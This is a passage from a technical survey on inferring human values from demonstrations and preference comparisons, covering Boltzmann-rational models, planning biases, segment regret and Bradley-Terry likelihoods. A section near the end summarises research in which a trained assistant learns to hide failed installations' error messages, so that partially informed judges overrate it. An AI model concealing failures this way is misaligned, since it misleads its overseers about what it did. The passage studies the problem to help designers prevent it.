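Skalse and Abate defend the causal entropy planner by arguing that people with limited abilities avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes. The planner's predictions fit that argument in the last column, but in the column before it, the planner gives the connection a higher probability than the plain Boltzmann rule does. This happens because any extra option raises the soft value, even the option of missing one's stop. The prediction therefore depends on whether the designer included the seats.

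Economists interpret the same equations in a way that makes better sense of this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the soft equations also follow from extending the random utility model to sequences of choices. In that model, the analyst lacks information, rather than the person choosing. A second seat then has value because one of the two may turn out to be next to a noisy passenger. On this interpretation, the causal entropy planner describes people whose reasons the analyst can't see better than it describes clumsy people.

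To fit this planner, a designer adjusts the reward until the model behaves like the demonstrator on average. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a reward built from weighted features, maximum-likelihood fitting comes down to repeating one update:

new weights = old weights + step size × (demonstrator's average features − model's average features)

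If people step on the rug less often than the model predicts, the designer lowers the weight on rug contact, solves the soft equations again, and repeats the comparison.

### Whole paths and single steps

Jeon and colleagues' formula for demonstrations scores whole paths, while the planners above choose one action at a time. Gleave and Toyer prove that scoring whole paths agrees with the causal entropy planner when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, a person can choose an action but can't choose which path follows.

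Suppose a walker can earn 3 points by going around a frozen pond, or try to cross it. Half the time the ice holds and the walker earns 5 points; otherwise it breaks and the walker loses 100. A designer who scores whole paths might weight each path by its exponentiated reward times the probability of its random events. At β = 1, going around gets a weight of exp(3) = 20.1, a dry crossing gets 0.5 × exp(5) = 74.2, and falling in gets almost zero. The model then predicts that the walker will step onto the ice with probability 0.787, although crossing loses 47.5 points on average. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the formula treats a person as able to choose lucky outcomes in exchange for a penalty. For an outcome with probability one half, that penalty is only log 2, or 0.69 points.

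The error also means the system learns almost nothing about the fear of falling in when it sees someone go around the pond. The whole-path formula gives going around a probability of 0.213 if falling in loses 100 points and 0.212 if falling in has no effect on the score. A model in which the person chooses step by step gives nearly 1 and 0.622.

The causal entropy planner avoids the problem because it conditions each action only on what has happened so far. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the older method's flaw as a bonus for randomness in the environment, which can draw a learned policy toward unpredictable places. Yet the older assumption is convenient. According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), researchers have used it to extend IRL to complex inputs such as images.

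It does little harm on roads, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Even on roads, though, a shortcut meant to save computation can imply an assumption about drivers. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) contrasts its system, which uses less computation to plan beyond a certain distance, with an earlier method that set all rewards beyond that distance to zero. The earlier method in effect assumes that drivers are short-sighted.

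### Faults as changes to the planning equation

So far the planners differ in how they handle noise, but people also make errors in a consistent direction. Chan and colleagues represent such faults by changing one part of the equation that an optimal planner solves:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state s, the maximum is over actions, and the sum is over next states. The paper studies eight departures from this equation.

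| Fault | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | An average weighted toward better actions replaces the maximum |
| Misjudged control | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′)ⁿ. Above n = 1, likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′) × exp(ω[r + γV(s′)]). Optimists have a positive ω |
| Distorted gains and losses | A gain r becomes log(1 + r), and a loss of size x becomes −c log(1 + x) |
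| Attention to peaks | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) replaces the sum |
| Short-sighted discounting | γ is smaller than it should be |
| Short horizon | The person looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) replaces the sum |

Two of the faults are false beliefs about how the world works. In the pond example, an optimist with ω = 1 is almost certain that the ice will hold. The whole-path formula skews the probabilities in exactly this way, so a designer who uses it where outcomes are random is assuming, probably unintentionally, that the demonstrator is an optimist.

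### One walk to the donut store

Evans and colleagues give a case in which the assumed planning fault reverses the conclusion about values. Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and stops to eat there. The donut chain has another branch closer to where she started.

If Alice is an optimal planner, the walk makes little sense. Someone who wanted the cafe would have gone on to it, and someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer branch. She may prefer donuts but not have known that the nearer branch was open. She may instead prefer the cafe but have given in to temptation. Or she may like the second branch better than the first.

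The temptation story relies on hyperbolic discounting. Evans and colleagues use a different formula for it from Chan and colleagues, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k = 1 and a donut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, while a cafe meal is worth 2 and then 4. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 6 and the donut 2. From a starting point nine steps from the nearer donut branch and twelve from the cafe, the discounted values are 0.24 for the donut and 0.44 for the cafe, so Alice heads for the cafe. At the door of the second branch, with the cafe two steps further on, the donut is worth 4 and the cafe 1.67, so she now prefers the donut.

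Alice is naive because she plans as if her later self will have the same preferences she has now. A sophisticated planner foresees that her preferences will change. Evans and colleagues' second character, Beth, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store. This could be sophisticated planning, but there are other explanations. For example, if a noodle shop on that route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

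Their program therefore infers values, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one test, the same person chose donuts twice and the cafe once, and the program inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had twice gone straight to the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Participants without this background more often mentioned false beliefs or plain preferences, which matched the model's inferences. Of the 50 people who saw the three meals, 54 percent thought that the walker preferred the cafe, which is not a clear majority given the 7-point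 margin of error. Agreement with human judges shows that the inference is a natural one to make, but not that it is true, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard.

### When a known fault helps

Chan and colleagues found that a fault in how a person plans often makes the person's values easier to infer, provided the system's model of the person includes that fault. They used simulated people because a real person's reward function isn't known, so there would be nothing to check the answer against. They measured accuracy by log loss, the average of −log of the probability that the system gives to the true reward, so lower is better.

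The first test used 20 random MDPs with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The system was given each simulated person's exact planner and 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior. Given enough steps, every fault except distorted gains and losses had some setting that led to better inference than optimal behavior did. At 30 steps, the best was optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by misjudged control with n = 0.1 and noisy choice with β = 10. At n = 0.1, people treat all possible outcomes as nearly equally likely, so they underestimate their control. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of the faults, because Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each, and many other settings made inference worse.

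Optimal behavior can be the same for many reward functions. In one grid world, a person can take a detour around a hole to reach a large reward, or take a small reward nearby. An optimal planner goes for the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or 0. Someone who looks only five steps ahead takes the small reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer can infer its value from their path.

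A simple proof shows the extreme case. One action gives a reward of θ, a whole number of at least 1, and the other gives nothing. An optimal planner always takes the first action, so its behavior contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. In principle this identifies θ exactly, but only if the observer knows β and the precise probability. At β = 1, a person with θ = 5 makes about 7 errors in a thousand choices and a person with θ = 6 makes 2 or 3, so telling them apart takes a lot of data.

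*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related result for one-off yes-or-no decisions. The trade-off a person makes between two kinds of mistake is easier to identify when the right answer is less certain, and it can still be identified when the person decides imperfectly.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two cars. The driver placed one of four possible weights on keeping up speed and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

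| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of the fitted weights to the true ones (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

With four equally likely weights, a system that learned nothing would have a log loss of 1.386, so the system learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, who merged in the same way whatever the weight on speed. Drivers who planned less far ahead and cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake the car in front. The last column comes from a second method, which fits a single set of weights. Chan and colleagues started that method's search at the true weights, so its results are probably better than a real system would get.

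They suggest that people could learn to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly to teach robots more. The driving result shows the limits of this idea, because dangerous driving made the behavior informative.

### What it costs to assume Boltzmann rationality

Chan and colleagues repeated the inference in the same simulations with a system that did not know the person's fault and always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. This harmed the inference much more than switching between any two correctly modeled faults did. In some cases the system would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its prior.

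They illustrate this with a short-sighted walker in the grid world. One reward is at the top and another at the bottom, and the walker heads for the bottom. A Boltzmann-rational person would do so only if the top reward were not much larger than the bottom one, so the system infers that it isn't. But the walker looks at most four steps ahead, cannot see the top reward from the starting point, and may value it far more than the bottom one.

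As a rough calculation, suppose the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one 1, and ignore discounting and slips on the ice. At β = 10, the model makes the walker's choice about exp(−30), or one ten-trillionth, as likely as going to the top, so one walk is enough to rule out the true rewards. At β = 1, the ratio would be about one in twenty. Part of the error therefore comes from assuming that people rarely make mistakes, and the comparison does not show how Boltzmann rationality would do with a lower β.

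An approximate model of the fault helped a good deal. In many cases, assuming the right fault but the wrong strength worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking a short horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, also did less harm. These are average results from small simulated tasks. However, Skalse and Abate prove that even slight errors in the discount factor or the model of the environment can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

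### Errors that people repeat

A person walks to work each day by route A, although route B is shorter. Under the Boltzmann rule each day is a fresh draw, so if the reward is known and fixed, four days on route A do not change the prediction that the person will probably take B on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that people are more consistent than this. They have habits and blind spots, and their errors tend to recur. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the Boltzmann rule once, to the choice of a whole policy:

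P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

π is a policy and J(π) is its expected total discounted reward. The observer doesn't know which policy the person has, so each action is evidence about later ones. After four days on route A, the model predicts route A.

When the reward is unknown, how strongly repeated choices favor one hypothesis depends on whether the person chose each time or chose a habit once. Suppose one hypothesis makes A better by one point a day and another makes B better by one point a day. At β = 1, four independent choices of A favor the first hypothesis by about 55 to 1. If the person instead chose a habit once, and β applies to the reward of an average day, the four days count as a single choice and the odds are about 2.7 to 1. In Laidlaw and Dragan's formula, β applies to the total reward over time, so a lasting habit counts for more, and a designer cannot simply reuse a β that suits single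 trips.

Large tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a random vector along with the current state. Each vector produces a different policy. Training favors policies that earn a high reward and vary widely. The system then infers which of these policies fit a person's actions so far.

They tested this on recorded games of Overcooked, in which two people cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, and it adapted to each player in under three minutes. Robot partners trained with the policy model also worked better with a simulated human than those trained with Boltzmann rationality.

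These tests measure prediction, not value inference, because the aim of the game was known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a planner that cannot explain behavior when the reward is known has no hope of inferring the reward when it is unknown. That is a good reason to reject Boltzmann rationality in such a task, but it does not show that their own model would recover the right values. A model that can attribute any repeated act to habit will also need more evidence to identify a real preference, such as when someone takes route A every day because they like the trees.

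### Demonstrators who are still learning

Habits are stable, but a new user of a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. A system that assumes a fixed policy will mistake those early experiments for settled taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like, and the answer depends on how that person learns.

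A weak assumption is that the person's average shortfall per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then do well at finding the best action by guessing the person's last action. But the assumption doesn't guarantee that the observer can learn how much the person values the alternatives. In the proof, someone takes the same action every time, and they would behave this way whether they valued only that action or valued all the actions equally.

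A stronger assumption is that the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule from their current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate converges on the truth. The observer can then work backward from how often the person has taken each action. For two actions, the estimated difference in reward is

(1/β) × log(share of first action / share of second action)

Suppose someone values thrillers 2 points above dramas and β = 1. Once they know their own taste, they pick thrillers 88 percent of the time. If their first 20 choices are evenly split, the estimated difference is about 1.4 after 100 films and about 1.9 after 1,000, so the early errors fade slowly. The method needs a known β and at least one choice of every action, and its accuracy guarantee is weak when people take some actions very rarely. These results are theoretical and use no data from people.

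*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) infers what a learner is after from how their behavior changes during the learning period, which averaging treats as contamination. It assumes that the learner changes their policy at each stage in the direction that increases reward fastest. The method was tested on simulated tasks. Many machines learn this way, but a person trying out film genres may well jump from one to another.

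### Evidence that would favor each planner

The most useful evidence comes from tasks in which the researcher knows the reward, such as a game with points or a test with cash prizes. If the reward is unknown, a difference in values can explain almost any pattern below. Where possible, the researcher should change one feature of the task at a time and see whether choices change as the planning model predicts.

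| Planner | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Practiced people almost never take the worse action, even when little is at stake | Errors persist when differences are small |
| Boltzmann-rational | Errors become rarer as the difference in value grows, and do not depend on earlier errors | A person makes the same error again and again |
| Boltzmann-rational, foreseeing errors | People avoid situations in which one slip would be costly | They accept such situations as readily as safe ones |
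| Maximum causal entropy | People prefer choices that leave several good options open | Adding a near-copy of a later option has no effect on the earlier choice |
| Short-sighted | Moving a distant reward closer changes the choice, and making it larger does not | People pass up small rewards for distant large ones |
| Hyperbolic | People abandon plans as a temptation comes near, or pay to avoid it | Choices between two dated rewards stay the same as the dates approach |
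| False belief | Telling people the relevant fact changes what they do | They already knew it |
| Optimistic | People's own forecasts are too favorable | Their forecasts are accurate and they take the gamble anyway |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | Each person repeats their own errors, and these differ between people | One person's errors vary from day to day |
| Learning | Errors become rarer with practice at an unchanged task | The error rate is flat from the start |

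More than one row can fit the same person, as when a short-sighted commuter is also new to the city. If the evidence cannot distinguish between two planners, a designer can follow Evans and colleagues and keep both in the inference, each with a prior probability. In Alice's case, the AI should then report a split belief about donuts and the cafe. Asking whether she knew of the nearer store would do more to resolve the uncertainty than watching her walk for another week.

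## Choosing what a judge is assumed to compare

A person who compares two segments, or short pieces of behavior, says which is better but not in what respect. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between the segments' scores into the probability that the person prefers one to the other, so the designer has to choose how to score a segment.

Most developers use the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment:

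partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose segment regret instead. It measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones:

segment regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V*(s) is the value of state s to someone who acts optimally from there on. Each term is the value the person loses by taking action aₜ instead of the best one, so a segment in which every action is optimal has zero regret. Lower regret is better, so the score is the negative of the regret.

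The third candidate, the change in expected return, measures how much better or worse off the segment leaves someone:

change in expected return = partial return + V*(last state) − V*(first state)

If every action has only one possible outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and this equals the negative of the regret. When outcomes are random, the two differ, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separate models. These formulas leave out discounting.

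### A scrape and a lottery ticket

Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape loses 1 point and a crash loses 50. The first car started out safe but can no longer stop by the end of its clip, while the second driver did as well as anyone could.

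| Score | Car heading for the wall | Car that escapes | Chance of preferring the escape (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Segment regret | 50 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| Change in expected return | −50 | 0 | Almost 1 |

Most people would presumably prefer the escape. A system that assumes judges compare partial return can fit that preference only by assigning a higher reward to scraping a wall than to driving toward one.

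A lottery example shows how regret differs from the change in expected return. Suppose a ticket costs 1 point and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100, so buying it loses 0.9 points on average. In a clip of someone who buys a ticket and wins, the partial return and the change in expected return are both 99, but the regret is 0.9. All three are zero in a clip of someone who buys nothing. A judge who compares regret would therefore prefer the clip of the person who bought nothing, while a judge who compares either of the other two would prefer the winner's. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

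### The delivery study

To find out which score fits real judgments, Knox and colleagues needed people whose reward function they knew, so they taught online workers to run a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the run. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin added $1, and a roadblock subtracted $1. After driving the van themselves, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret favor different segments.

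The researchers dropped 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at least once, hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. They understood the rewards well, so the study tests the likelihood more cleanly than one with hurried annotators would, but its participants are less typical.

The table gives the average loss on preferences held out from fitting. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model assigned to the choice a person made.

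| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Segment regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Fitted mix | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but all the improvements over guessing were modest. Letting each model treat some answers as random guesses did not help.

With the largest weight set to 1, the fitted mix gives a weight of −0.53 to the value of the first state, 1 to the partial return and 0.94 to the value of the last state. Pure regret would have weights of −1, 1 and 1, and partial return alone would have 0, 1 and 0. So people cared about where a segment ended almost as much as about what happened in it, but they allowed for a bad starting position only about half as much as regret requires. In the car example, they would give the second driver only partial credit for starting in trouble.

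The researchers then fitted a reward function to the preferences under each model, computed the best way to drive for that reward, and scored the driving by the true reward. On their scale, 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. Both models always scored above 0.9 when fitted to all the preferences or to as few as a tenth of them. With smaller samples of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model scored above 0.9 more often.

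The data in this comparison favor the partial-return model, because they include a second round of preferences that the researchers collected solely to help it. After the first round of 1,437 preferences, the partial-return model had scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model had scored 0.999. The second round added pairs in which only one segment ended the run, and pairs in which both did but at different moments. When the researchers removed the pairs with segments that ended early, the partial-return model's score fell back to −12.7.

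They also ran simulations on 100 random grids in which each model learned from preferences that it had generated itself. With 30 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving on 83 grids and the partial return model on 73. With 3,000, the figures were 96 and 91. When each model learned from preferences generated by the other, the partial return model performed better than the regret model. The regret model may therefore be more sensitive to people judging in ways it doesn't assume.

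Regret is also harder to compute, because V* and Q* depend on the reward that the system is trying to learn. In principle, the system has to solve the whole task again each time it adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues avoid this by computing in advance how much of each reward feature each policy in a stored set would collect. For any candidate weights, a stored policy's value is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest such value approximates V*. This works only if some stored policy does well under the candidate reward, which is hard to ensure in a large task.

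### Preferences that fit opposite goals

The score of −12.7 has a simple explanation. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every move, and the system considers adding a constant c to every reward. If both segments have three steps and partial returns R₁ and R₂, the constant cancels:

(R₁ + 3c) − (R₂ + 3c) = R₁ − R₂

With c = 2, each ordinary move earns 1 point instead of costing 1, but every preference has the same probability as before. To maximize this altered reward, the van should drive around forever instead of reaching its destination quickly, as it should under the true reward. Adding the constant is harmless only if every run lasts equally long. Regret does change, because adding the constant changes which moves are optimal.

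Segments that end early fix this if the designer assumes that nothing after the end of a run has any value. A two-step run then gains 2c while a three-step segment gains 3c, so the constant no longer cancels. Knox and colleagues point out that this is a further assumption about the judge. A judge who thinks finishing early frees the van for another delivery does value the time afterward.

Random outcomes can also keep comparisons of partial returns from identifying the best action. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is 11, the gamble averages 0.5, so gambling is best. If the win is 9, the gamble averages −0.5, so the safe action is best. A judge who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't show whether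 the person would want the machine to gamble.

Under regret, the preferences do change. With a win of 11, the gamble has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. With a win of 9, the safe action has a regret of 0 and the gamble has a regret of 0.5.

As with demonstrators, judges' errors can help in principle, because their frequency reveals the size of the gap. At β = 1, a judge would prefer safety to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,100. At β = 0.1, the rates would be 25 and 29 percent, which roughly a thousand comparisons could distinguish. Knox and colleagues object to relying on human error to take exactly this form. In ten simulated grids with an even chance of winning 1,000 or losing 50, the regret model always led to near-optimal behavior and the partial-return model never did.

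They also prove that an unlimited number of regret-based preferences always identifies the best actions. Only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, so the judge ranks these segments highest, and the ranking shows which actions are optimal in each state. The proof allows for errors as long as the judge picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time.

The proof assumes that people judge by regret, which can be implausible. In the gamble with a win of 11, for example, someone judging by regret must rate a loss of 10 above a safe zero. The proof also guarantees only a reward with the same best actions as the true reward in the current task, and two such rewards can have different best actions in a new task.

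### Judges with mistaken beliefs

The regret model assumes that judges can tell optimal behavior from suboptimal behavior. To challenge this assumption, Knox and colleagues designed the delivery grid so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran further studies on similar grids, mainly to test whether training or a reworded question could make judges conform to a chosen model. Their control groups, which received neither, agreed with error-free regret in 56 to 73 percent of choices and with error-free partial return in 49 to 60 percent.

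In another grid, where tunnels sent the vehicle to a random exit, the control group matched regret in 65.9 percent of choices and the change in expected return in 67.8 percent. With ten people in the group, this difference is too small to tell whether they were judging decisions or outcomes.

Even people who knew the rules and the rewards went against the regret model's predictions in at least a quarter of their choices. Some of these choices may be slips. But if a judge is consistently wrong about how the world works, an AI using the regret model will mistake the false belief for a value. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show this with an example in which a robot heads for treasure on a grid and the judge wrongly believes that the grid wraps around at the edges.

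To put numbers on their example, suppose the corridor has eight squares, with the treasure on square 8 and the robot on square 2. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and reaching the treasure adds 10. Segment A goes one step left, to square 1. Segment B goes two steps right, to square 4. A judge who thinks the corridor wraps around believes that one more step left from square 1 would reach the treasure.

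| What the judge compares | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards so far | −1 | −2 | 0.731 |
| Rewards so far and to come, correct map | 2 | 4 | 0.119 |
| Rewards so far and to come, wrong map | 8 | 4 | 0.982 |

Suppose the judge has the wrong map and picks A. A system that has the right map and assumes regret sees the judge approve of a step away from the treasure. It concludes that something valuable is at the left end of the corridor.

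Marklund and Van Roy recommend scoring segments by their bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(last state)

Here V is what the judge expects to happen after the segment, whether or not the judge is right, and the system fits V and the reward together. It can separate them because a state in the middle of a segment contributes only its reward, while the last state contributes only the judge's expectations. In chess, for example, a judge may usually prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The fitted V can then account for the advantage of having captured the queen, so that the fitted reward is for winning alone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

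Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated judges who shared a goal on a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a large number for 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because the judge's expectations then cancel.

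They also worked out whether a system with unlimited data would learn a reward that matches the judge's preferences when it assumes one score and the judge uses another. The table assumes that the system itself knows how the environment works.

| What judges compare | System assumes partial return | System assumes regret | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
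| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions when data are plentiful. But it adds a second unknown function, and no one in this study tested whether real judges' expectations fit it. Assuming partial return still works when well-informed judges actually compare regret, because a system that mistakes the resulting score for a reward can still find the best actions.

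### When the segment is a whole answer

When an annotator compares two chatbot answers to the same prompt, the prompt is the state and each answer is a single action, so each segment has one step. Partial return is then the reward of the answer, and regret is V*(prompt) − Q*(prompt, answer). Both answers share a prompt, so V* cancels and only the difference in Q* affects the choice. If the exchange ends after the answer, Q* equals the reward and the two models predict the same choice probabilities.

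The two assumptions can lead an AI to infer different values when the conversation continues. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and one answer guesses what the user meant while the other asks for a missing detail. An annotator who compares what each answer delivers will prefer a decent guess, but one who thinks about where the conversation is going may prefer the question, because it leads to a better answer on the next turn. An AI that assumes partial return would conclude from that second choice that people enjoy being asked for details.

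*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) uses this difference to reinterpret how developers train chatbots. Developers typically fit a score to single answers and then train the model to give the highest-scoring answer at each turn. If the score is a reward, this procedure ignores all later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. Comparisons of one-step segments can't justify that setting, because the discount factor doesn't affect a single step's partial return.

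If annotators judge by regret, the same procedure makes sense. The score already includes an answer's effect on later turns, so it is right to pick the highest-scoring answer at each turn. Only the meaning of the score has changed, while the training data and computation are identical.

What the score means starts to matter when a developer uses it in another way, such as adding it up over a long conversation. Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for that prompt. This is harmless when the system chooses between answers to one prompt, but a sum over several prompts includes an arbitrary level from each.

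The regret interpretation also requires annotators to foresee how each answer will affect the rest of the conversation, which they can't do if they don't know what the system actually did.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

An AI system that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the judge's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who sees observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of states s, and compares expected returns under that belief. The score of what the judge sees is

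score(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is the true return of sequence s and the sum runs over all the sequences that the judge considers possible.

In their main example, an assistant can hide the error messages from a failed installation. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a failed one is worth −5 whether or not anyone sees the error, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A judge who sees a log with no error and no new software thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10 percent chance that it hid a failure. The empty log's score is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

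A system that assumes the judge saw everything will learn that a hidden failure is worth −0.5 instead of −5. If attempts succeed half the time, their true average value is −0.5, so the assistant should leave the computer alone. But if the assistant hides its failures, an attempt appears to be worth (4 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.75, while doing nothing appears to be worth −0.5, so the assistant learns to try the installation and hide the errors.

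Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for when a system makes judges overestimate its performance by more than they otherwise would. In overjustification, the system gives up some actual performance to stop judges from underestimating it, for instance by filling the output with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, a system that looks best to judges but isn't actually optimal must show at least one of these failures.

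They then ask what happens if the designer replaces the likelihood with one that includes the judge's belief. In the installation example, let x be the value of doing nothing and y the value of a hidden failure. The judge's choices reveal only that

0.9x + 0.1y = −0.5

The true values, x = 0 and y = −5, satisfy this equation. But so do x = −1 and y = 4, which would make a hidden failure as good as a success. If the designer also assumes that a failure is equally bad whether or not anyone sees it, then y = −5 and the ambiguity disappears.

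Lang and colleagues show that, in general, the feedback cannot rule out any change to the returns that leaves all of the judge's expectations the same. Sometimes the only such change is adding a constant, but in other cases the ambiguity is large enough to allow unlimited performance loss. In small experiments, modeling the judge's limited view improved the learned behavior, but the method requires the designer to know what the judge believes.

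Nobody can write down a person's probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of the features that the person cares about:

score(o) = Σ (believed strength of feature i) × (value of feature i)

In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. If the system accounts for a judge's belief that the ball was in the hand, it can interpret the approval as approval of grasping.

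This again leaves some ambiguity. If judges believe that grasping and lifting go together in every clip, the system can infer only the combined value of the two from their feedback, and can't evaluate a hand that grasps without lifting. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the judges' beliefs across all the clips span every combination of features that can occur.

The designer doesn't have a list of the judge's features either. According to Lang and Forré, the designer can use a different set of features if a linear formula can translate them into the judge's features in a way that matches the judge's beliefs about each clip, and if those beliefs are also varied enough when expressed in the new features. They propose adapting a large pretrained AI model to supply such features. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal. If the pretrained model shares the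 judge's blind spots less than expected, its features would misrepresent what the judge believed.

### Signs of the wrong comparison

A wrong assumption about what judges compare often shows in the trained system's behavior. The comparisons in the last column can help confirm the cause.

| Behavior of the trained system | Likely fault in the likelihood | Comparison to collect |
|---|---|---|
| It avoids finishing the task | It assumes partial return, and all the segments had the same length | Segments that end at different times |
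| It seeks out things that people wanted only as steps toward something else | It treats expected future reward as reward | Segments that end in the same state |
| It takes bad gambles, or refuses good ones | It treats judgments of outcomes as judgments of decisions | A good bet that lost against a safe option |
| Its work looks better to judges than to an auditor with full access | It assumes that judges saw everything | The same pair with and without the full record |

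For the last of these, the designer should also ask the judges what they think the system did. A wrong answer identifies the false belief, while a changed preference shows only that the missing information mattered.

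## Weighing what people say against what they choose

What people say they want often conflicts with their everyday choices. Someone who says in a survey that they want to read more long articles may then watch short videos for an hour. Before combining the two kinds of evidence, a designer has to decide what the likelihood model for each assumes about the person.

| | If the evidence is a statement | If the evidence is an everyday choice |
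|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The person can predict what they would want in the situation described | The person knew the options and their consequences |
| Self-control | The wish counts even if the person would give in to temptation | Impulse did not decide the matter |
| Incentives | The person answered with care although little depended on it | The person bore the costs and got the benefits |
| Honesty | The person was not trying to please, impress or sway the result | The person was not acting for an audience |

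### Giving each source its own error scale

Transport economists need both kinds of evidence. Records of real trips can't show how people would value a railway that doesn't exist yet, while a survey can describe it but can't make anyone ride it. The economists therefore fit one set of values to both sources and give each source s its own rationality coefficient:

P(option i | source s) ∝ exp(β_s v(i))

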